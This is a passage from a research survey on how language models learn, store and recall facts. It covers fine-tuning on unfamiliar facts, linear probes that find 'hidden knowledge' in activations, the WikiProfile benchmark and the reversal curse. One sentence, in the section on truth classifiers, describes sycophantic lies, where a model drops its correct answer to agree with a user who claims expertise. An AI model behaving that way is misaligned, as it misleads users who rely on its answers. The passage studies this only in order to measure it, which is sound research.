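Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, preserved the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach only a style of answering. Tests on a larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) gave similar results. Compared with training on known facts only, the models scored 11 to 12 points lower on held-out facts after ordinary training and 2 to 3 points lower after self-distillation.

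Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts. The small model dropped from 64% to 43% under ordinary fine-tuning, and to 58% with self-distillation. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts started at about 16% and stayed near 14% under ordinary fine-tuning, but training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut it to about 5%. A developer who trains only on HighlyKnown facts may therefore lose some of what the model barely knows.

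Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies. With standard training, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any run, while with self-distillation it ended 1.7 points below. But accuracy had first risen, so standard training left the model only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

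### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might overwrite old ones that it represents in a similar way. To test these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

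The model fully learned the new facts about invented places, whether the places had realistic names or codes. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its score on real places it had known by 39 points, while a million facts about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. In a test with 10,000 facts, which included names that mixed real pieces with code, the drop grew steadily as the model's representations of the invented places became more similar to those of the real ones, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

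They explain this with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject as a list of numbers, k, and each possible answer as a direction u in its output. Learning that a new subject has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the answer directions weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The last factor measures how much the model's representations of the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Learning a fact about a code pushes the answer for Milan only weakly, because the two representations overlap little. The model loses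 the old answer if the pushes add up to more than that answer's lead over the next best one, which would also explain why MaybeKnown facts are more fragile.

The codes are good evidence against the simplest forms of the first two explanations, since they gave the model as much practice at answering and took up as much room. They don't rule out a narrower habit, in which a model trained on Bergadena learns to guess when it sees a name that looks like a place, and a model trained on codes learns to guess only when it sees a code.

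In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that learning new facts made a model attend less to the person's name in a question and more to the words around it. Errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, even if the meaning was different. This fits an account based on similarity, but the similarity is in the wording of the question rather than in the name.

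Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether they filled a whole category. If every university in the training data was new to the model, even a few did serious harm, but including some known universities reduced the harm. Putting known facts at the end of training also helped. When they made up 20% of the data, accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) trained a small set of added weights and found that models learned the most new facts from a mix of Unknown and HighlyKnown facts, but this mix made them worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The fine-tuned models also expressed uncertainty less often.

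### How much the categories depend on the test

A fact's category depends on the prompts, the number of samples and the temperature. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 and one wrong answer 0.95. At temperature 1, the right answer is almost certain to appear in 160 samples, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. At SliCK's temperature of 0.5, the chance per sample drops to about 0.3%, and there is a 64% chance that none of the 160 samples is right, which would make the fact Unknown.

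The number of samples matters just as much. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 170 tries will all fail 18% of the time, but six tries will all fail 94% of the time. "Unknown" in *HACK* is therefore a much weaker claim than "Unknown" in SliCK, and both mean only that the right answer did not appear in the samples. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models got more questions right at least once, including on EntityQuestions, so some facts that look Unknown without reasoning would be Known with it.

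Sampling more answers makes a lucky correct guess more likely, as does asking the question in more ways. When asked what Scott McGrew does, PaLM 2-S answered film director, actor, musician and journalist, so "journalist" may have come up only because it is a common profession. Some facts may be classed as Unknown because the question is ambiguous. For example, several American towns are called Benedict, and only one is in Hubbard County.

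These problems matter more when judging a single fact than in the training experiments, which compare thousands of facts at a time. Mislabelling a few facts would usually shrink the measured difference between groups rather than create one. The results also held with different prompts, sample counts and temperatures in the studies by Ye and Kaplan and their colleagues.

### From short questions to long answers

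Most of these experiments used questions that can be answered in a few words, but people often ask chatbots for explanations or biographies. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split the replies in a real instruction dataset into single claims. For each claim that required knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. By this test, Qwen knew 79% of the claims.

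Becker and colleagues then rewrote the replies so that all, half or none of these claims were known, and trained a model on each version. When the models wrote biographies of 500 people, 52% of the claims were correct for the model trained on all known claims, 40% for the half-known version and 39% for the version with none known. Training on unknown facts therefore makes long answers less accurate too, but not in proportion to the number of unknown facts, since accuracy fell almost as much when half the claims were unknown as when all were.

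The model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two models, and it produced fewer correct claims in total than either of them. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the difference must have come from the other replies, which in two of the sets trained the model to state things it did not know.

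## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

A model may never produce the right answer to a question, yet still score it above every wrong one when given the candidates. SliCK would classify such a fact as Unknown, because it counts only the answers a model produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. This definition lets researchers compare the knowledge they can measure from a model's outputs with the knowledge they can measure from its activations.

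### Knowledge as ranking

For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, including aliases, and W the set of plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as other venues. A scoring method S uses the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| · |W|)

Each pair has one answer a from A and one answer w from W. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. (K here is a score, not the set of everything people know.) A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one in every pair for every wording, and 0 otherwise.

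Suppose two scoring methods give these invented scores to five answers about where Oasis first played:

| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Tut's | No | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| The Boardwalk | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The Haçienda | No | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The Apollo | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The Boardwalk club in Manchester | Yes | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs. By answer probability, "the Boardwalk" ranks above the Haçienda and the Apollo, and the longer name ranks above none of the wrong answers, so K_q = 2/6 ≈ 0.33. By the classifier's scores, "the Boardwalk" ranks above all three wrong answers and the longer name ranks above two, so K_q = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The model knows the fact much better by the second method, although it would still usually answer "King Tut's".

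### External and internal scores

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. *Inside-Out* tests three:

- **Answer probability**, P(a | q), is the chance that the model generates exactly the answer a.
- **Length-adjusted probability** is P(a | q)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens, so that a long name doesn't lose just for being long.
- **P(True)**, which Gekhman and colleagues had compared with SliCK, is here the probability of "correct" when the model must judge a candidate answer "correct" or "incorrect".

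An internal score can use anything the model computes while producing its output. *Inside-Out* ran each question and candidate answer through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right.

A model has hidden knowledge if at least one internal score gives a higher average K over a set of facts than every possible external score, and the difference is statistically significant.

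The team trained the classifier on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If they had used all of the model's answers, most of the right ones would have come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising familiar questions. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test set.

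### What the study found

The study tested three open-weight models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Its roughly 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Such questions are hard to answer by guessing and usually have one clear answer. For each question, the team collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model graded them against a database. For 64% of questions, the database's answer was not among these answers, so the team added it to the candidates.

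The classifier beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (0.7 instead of 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, which means these models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how much the methods can differ. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

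| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs won | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By the classifier's scores, Gemma knows this fact perfectly, because K depends only on the order of the scores and both right answers rank above every wrong one. But the classifier gives even the best answer a probability below one half, so if it had to label each candidate right or wrong, it would label all six wrong. Both right answers also repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a classifier that favoured such answers would also rank both above every wrong answer.

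For 56% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples. For some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the database's answer above every wrong candidate. The share falls to 7.2% if the answer's probability must also be below 0.01. An answer with even a 0.3% chance per sample would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so more sampling would seldom help with these questions.

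The team also used the classifier to choose one answer from the samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Classifier | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Classifier, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
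| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The classifier beat greedy decoding by an average of 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Gemma gained least, although it had the most hidden knowledge. This is possible because K counts every pair in which a right answer outscores a wrong one, while a right answer is chosen only if it outscores every wrong one. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so we can't tell how much of the gain required access to activations.

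### Whether the external scores had a fair chance

The definition covers every possible external score, but the study compared only three. The team argues that one internal score, the classifier's, is enough because they want to show only that hidden knowledge exists. Even so, any better external score would shrink the gap. The classifier was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. A fairer comparison would use an external score trained on the same labels but based only on the output probabilities.

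Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from given premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A classifier trained on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking conclusions by the margin, the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no", was correct 89% of the time and required no training. The model always answered yes because every margin was positive, and raising the cut-off above zero increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ranking was correct 98.0% of the time using the margin and 98.9% using the classifier.

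These results weaken the findings of *Inside-Out* less than they may seem to. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a general bias towards "yes" can't lower it. P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the margin between its two options, so *Inside-Out* had in effect already tested the margin as a baseline, and its classifier still did better. The logic task also supplied all the premises in the prompt, whereas *Inside-Out* tested stored facts. But the results show that a model's answers can make it look completely ignorant even when its output probabilities contain most of the information a classifier can find.

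The team also departed from the definition of K by using one wording per question instead of averaging over all wordings. They explain that sampling and marking 1,000 answers per question already took a lot of computation. Some facts they count as hidden may therefore be ordinary prompt-sensitive knowledge. If the question had mentioned that the Volvo B58 is a bus, Gemma might have stopped answering "BMW". The prompt also told the models to return only the answer, so they could not write out any reasoning. Gekhman's later work with Aharoni found that reasoning lets models produce right answers that otherwise never appear in their samples.

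### What the classifier may have learned

A linear classifier for a model of this size has only a few thousand weights, and this one was trained on other facts, so it can't have memorised whom the people in the test married. The information must come from the model or from the candidate answers. The text of an answer can reveal a lot about whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the activations did. For a 4-billion-parameter model with carefully checked labels, the text features scored 95% and the activations 82%. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot.

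The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer clues, but their wording may still be one. The right answers in the training set matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which can produce odd strings. In the test, the right answers that the team added by hand also had the database's wording, and their rivals came from the model. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise names that look like database entries. Adding a wrong name from the same database to each list could test this. If the classifier often ranked that name first, the 9% figure would mean much less.

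Another worry is that classifiers detect how hard a question is, which they could do with any model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. In most cases, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any difference. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in maths.

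A model's activations therefore contain some information, but not much, about which facts that particular model has. *Inside-Out* largely avoids the problem of question difficulty because it compares answers to the same question.

### How well truth classifiers work on new data

If a classifier has found a model's representation of truth, it should also work on sentences unlike those it trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on plain statements about other subjects were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts. On versions of those facts negated with "not", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

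Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned to detect something that only correlates with truth in the training sentences. For example, a classifier might detect whether the main words of a sentence are related. It would then label both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.

Later work made progress on negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested every layer of several newer models. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a classifier trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 of 32 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified almost all the negated versions. From the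 middle layers onward, it classified both kinds well. The model seems to represent a sentence's form in earlier layers than its truth.

This can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. They also used an older model, and small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, and either difference may have mattered.

Classifiers that detect a model's errors on one task usually work less well on others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers on ten datasets. On TriviaQA, a classifier using one Mistral model's activations at the answer tokens ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best score based on output probabilities. On datasets they had not been trained on, the classifiers rarely did better than the output probabilities, except on tasks that needed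 similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that classifiers generally failed on new tasks but transferred among three collections of factual questions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a general representation of truth even when a classifier trained on one kind of statement fails on another. Classifiers trained on a single kind carried over well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A classifier trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the model did have a general signal that training on a single kind had not found.

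*Inside-Out* trains and tests its classifier on the same four types of question, which makes the classifier's task easier. The results on transfer suggest that the classifier would also work on other short factual questions, but less reliably on medical explanations or maths. A low internal K on those harder tasks would not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because the classifier could be at fault.

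### Does the model use what the classifier reads?

A classifier that finds the correct answer in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model knows it, because the classifier may combine the activations in a way the model never does. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two classifiers, one trained to find the correct option and the other to predict which option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice more than 90% of the time. Both the correct option and the model's choice can therefore be predicted from the activations, and the two predictions sometimes differ.

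Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the output changes. Ying and colleagues did this with truth directions, the patterns that their classifiers use to separate true from false. They added these directions to the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and measured the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one on about 1,000 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effect was smallest when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, which is when hidden knowledge would be most useful. Ying and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering strengthens knowledge the model already shows and rarely corrects its errors.

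Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a similar gap in Pythia models. They replaced the names of real people and companies in factual sentences with similar-sounding invented names. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a classifier could usually tell the real names from the invented ones using the model's activations. Yet the models mostly continued sentences about invented people with specific details, such as a named birthplace, even when a safe phrase like "his hometown" would have fitted. Pythia models have only been pretrained, so nobody had trained them to be vague about unfamiliar names.

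Under the ranking definition, a model knows a fact if a suitable score ranks the right answer first, even if the model never gives that answer. This is a weak sense of knowing for someone who wants to know which answers a model can give. Calderon and colleagues instead use a behavioural account, inferring that a model has stored a fact from what it can produce in a familiar context.

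## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues give it a passage like the one it probably learned the fact from, cut off just before the answer. If the model can finish the passage but cannot answer ordinary questions about the fact, they conclude that the fact is in its weights but the model has failed to recall it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) drew a similar distinction using models trained on invented biographies. Unless the training text presented the facts in varied ways, those models could memorise a biography but still fail to answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people.

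### One passage is enough, but every question counts

Calderon and colleagues collect eight responses to each task q, and another language model marks them. The grade for the task is

g(q) = c_q / (c_q + i_q),

where c_q is the number of right answers and i_q the number of wrong ones. Refusals and partly right answers do not count either way. Let E_k be the set of tasks that place the model in a training-like context for fact k, and let Q̂_k be the tested questions about k, which here include reversed ones. Then

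- a model **encodes** k if g(q) > τ for some q in E_k, and
- a model **knows** k if g(q) > τ for every q in Q̂_k.

The threshold τ is 0.5, so right answers must outnumber wrong ones.

The first definition uses "some" because a single success is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. The passage does not contain the answer, so a model that lacks the fact should rarely produce it. A single failure is weak evidence that the fact is missing, since the model may have continued the sentence in another sensible way. The second definition uses "every" because someone who knows a fact should be able to use it however the question is asked. A fact that a model encodes but does not know closely resembles prompt-sensitive knowledge, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge is also of this kind.

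One of the facts tested concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first encoding task, the model continues a passage that gives the year and city in which the band formed, names three founders and breaks off at "along with bassist". The correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. A second encoding task uses the same passage but ends with a question, which suits chat models better than an unfinished sentence. The four knowledge questions omit the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

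The encoding tasks always run with thinking switched off, to stop the model from working out the answer from other facts. The knowledge questions run both ways, which yields five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
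| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model knew the fact without thinking but failed both encoding tasks. Calderon and colleagues attributed these cases to noise or marking errors.

### What 13 models had stored

The facts make up a benchmark called WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts and write the questions. Each fact had to be stable over time, hard to guess and specific enough to have one right answer. Gemini checked the questions with Google Search, and a fact was dropped if any question about it had several defensible answers. Fewer than half of 5,000 candidates remained. The researchers also inspected 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

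The final set has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each: the two encoding tasks, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Testing 13 models in two modes, with eight responses per task, produced about 4.5 million responses. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
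|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

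Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of the facts even though it had stored them, and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. With thinking, the figures were still 11% and 12%. Missing facts therefore explain only a small part of their errors on this benchmark. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled slightly less than GPT-4.1, so its better overall result came from thinking.

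From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, with a peak of 33% at 12 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily get better at recalling them. However, a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. The smallest Gemma model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had stored and the largest recalled 47%, so by that measure recall improved a great deal with size.

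### How much of the gap comes from the tests

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. This difference alone can make a model seem to have stored facts it cannot recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task or question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It will pass at least one encoding task 99% of the time but answer all four questions correctly only 66% of the time, so it will seem to have stored nearly every fact but be unable to recall about a third of them.

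Results for two wordings of the same question are probably not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. Calderon and colleagues also tried thresholds as high as 0.99, at which a single wrong answer fails a task, and the leading models still passed the encoding test for nearly all the facts.

The requirement to answer in both directions matters more. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had stored, but it knew only about 65% of them by the full definition. Someone asking where Oasis first played may not care whether the model can also name the band from the venue. For that user, GPT-5 fails on 17% of the stored facts, about half the rate under the full definition.

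The passage may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. Passages average 116 words, and a model can learn a lot from them about the kind of answer it needs. Switching off thinking does not prevent this. *ImplicitHop* (2026), a test of how models combine facts, found that three large models could chain up to three facts from a prompt with at least 94% accuracy while thinking was off. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not reveal the answers, but a stronger model can infer more from the same hints. As with the search for the best wording, a good control would use facts from after the model's training.

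Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But even one token carries information, so a model might guess the answer, just as a person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

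Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with the first token of a wrong answer, such as "L" for London. They matched the two for type of answer and for the probability the model had given them. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The models seem to have stored something about these answers, but success after a hint remains weak evidence about any single fact.

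WikiProfile also covers only facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers have good reason to train on Wikipedia. A model that has stored 98% of these facts may have stored far fewer from local newspapers or old technical manuals. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources.

### Rare facts

Older work found that language models do badly on rare facts, and usually blamed a lack of capacity to store them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

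| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The gap was 5 percentage points for storage and 21 for recall. It was clearly larger for recall in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

In relative terms, however, rarity still affects storage more than recall. Gemini 3 Pro lacked 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. Among stored facts, it failed to recall rare ones only 2.4 times as often as popular ones. But the model now lacks so few facts that most of its errors on rare facts are failures of recall. About 35% of the rare facts were stored but could not be recalled directly.

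Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count to show a stronger pattern.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and then asked it for the name that matched a description. GPT-3 was right 97% of the time when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name.

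The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. When the prompt included the fact, the model could easily reverse it.

The usual explanation is that the model never learned the reverse link. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers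 one remedy, which is to train on every text a second time with the word order reversed and names kept intact.

Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The models they tested had trouble with reversed questions, but this disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. In that format, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. The researchers argue that models without the reverse link would struggle with multiple choice too.

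The multiple-choice results have another possible explanation. When the options include Oasis, the model can use its stored link from Oasis to the Boardwalk and check that this matches the question, without needing a stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Success in multiple choice may therefore show only that the model has stored the fact in one direction, which the encoding test had already established.

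Recognising an answer may also take less knowledge than producing it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed OLMo models through training, using their public intermediate versions. When a model could already handle a fact in a recognition format such as multiple choice, it could also handle it in other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, excluding true-or-false questions. When a model could already produce a fact, it could handle it in other formats 40% to 90% of the time.

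Elhelo and colleagues also found that the same fact depends on partly different weights in different formats. In one set of tests on countries' official languages, they disabled the few parts of a model that mattered most for one fact in one format. Accuracy on that fact fell by 29% to 89% in that format and by at most 8% in the others. If a model holds several partial copies of a fact, each tied to a format, it is too simple to describe a recall failure as losing access to a single stored fact.

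Experiments that overcome the reversal curse support the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The models could then answer many reversed questions, but only if the training had sometimes hidden A. Even then, their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if they had stored two separate facts. The models were small, and most of the facts were invented.

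A large model trained on the web has probably been trained on text that states many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so it may well have stored some reverse links that it cannot easily use. WikiProfile cannot distinguish these facts from those the model has stored in only one direction.

### How thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, that comparison is based on only about 40 facts. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

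Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for how thinking could help a model answer correctly. It might make answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall the stored fact itself. Models trained to think became right more consistently, which greater variety would not explain. Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but less often got nearly all of them right, as expected if their answers had become more varied.

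It is harder to rule out that the model infers the answer instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues argue that their questions need no chain of reasoning, and that thinking mostly helps with stored facts. But as they partly concede, a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, so thinking could mostly help with stored facts even if it works by inference.

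In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested two mechanisms directly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this meaningless filler raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and from 46% to 55% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." did worse than the long version, so length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler stopped helping at around 2,000 tokens.

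The other mechanism is factual priming, in which related facts make the right answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model first answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly answered Birendra when given its own list of earlier kings.

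The same mechanism can spread errors. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 32% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions cause errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

Elhelo and colleagues suggest that thinking may also let a model use copies of a fact tied to other formats. When they disabled the weights for the question's format, accuracy fell less with step-by-step reasoning than without it, but it fell more with reasoning when they disabled the weights for a different format. Thinking may also turn a reversed question into a series of direct ones. For example, a model can find Oasis by listing Manchester bands and recalling where each began, even if it has no stored link from the Boardwalk to the band. Gekhman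 and colleagues did find that the model's thinking often listed candidate answers.

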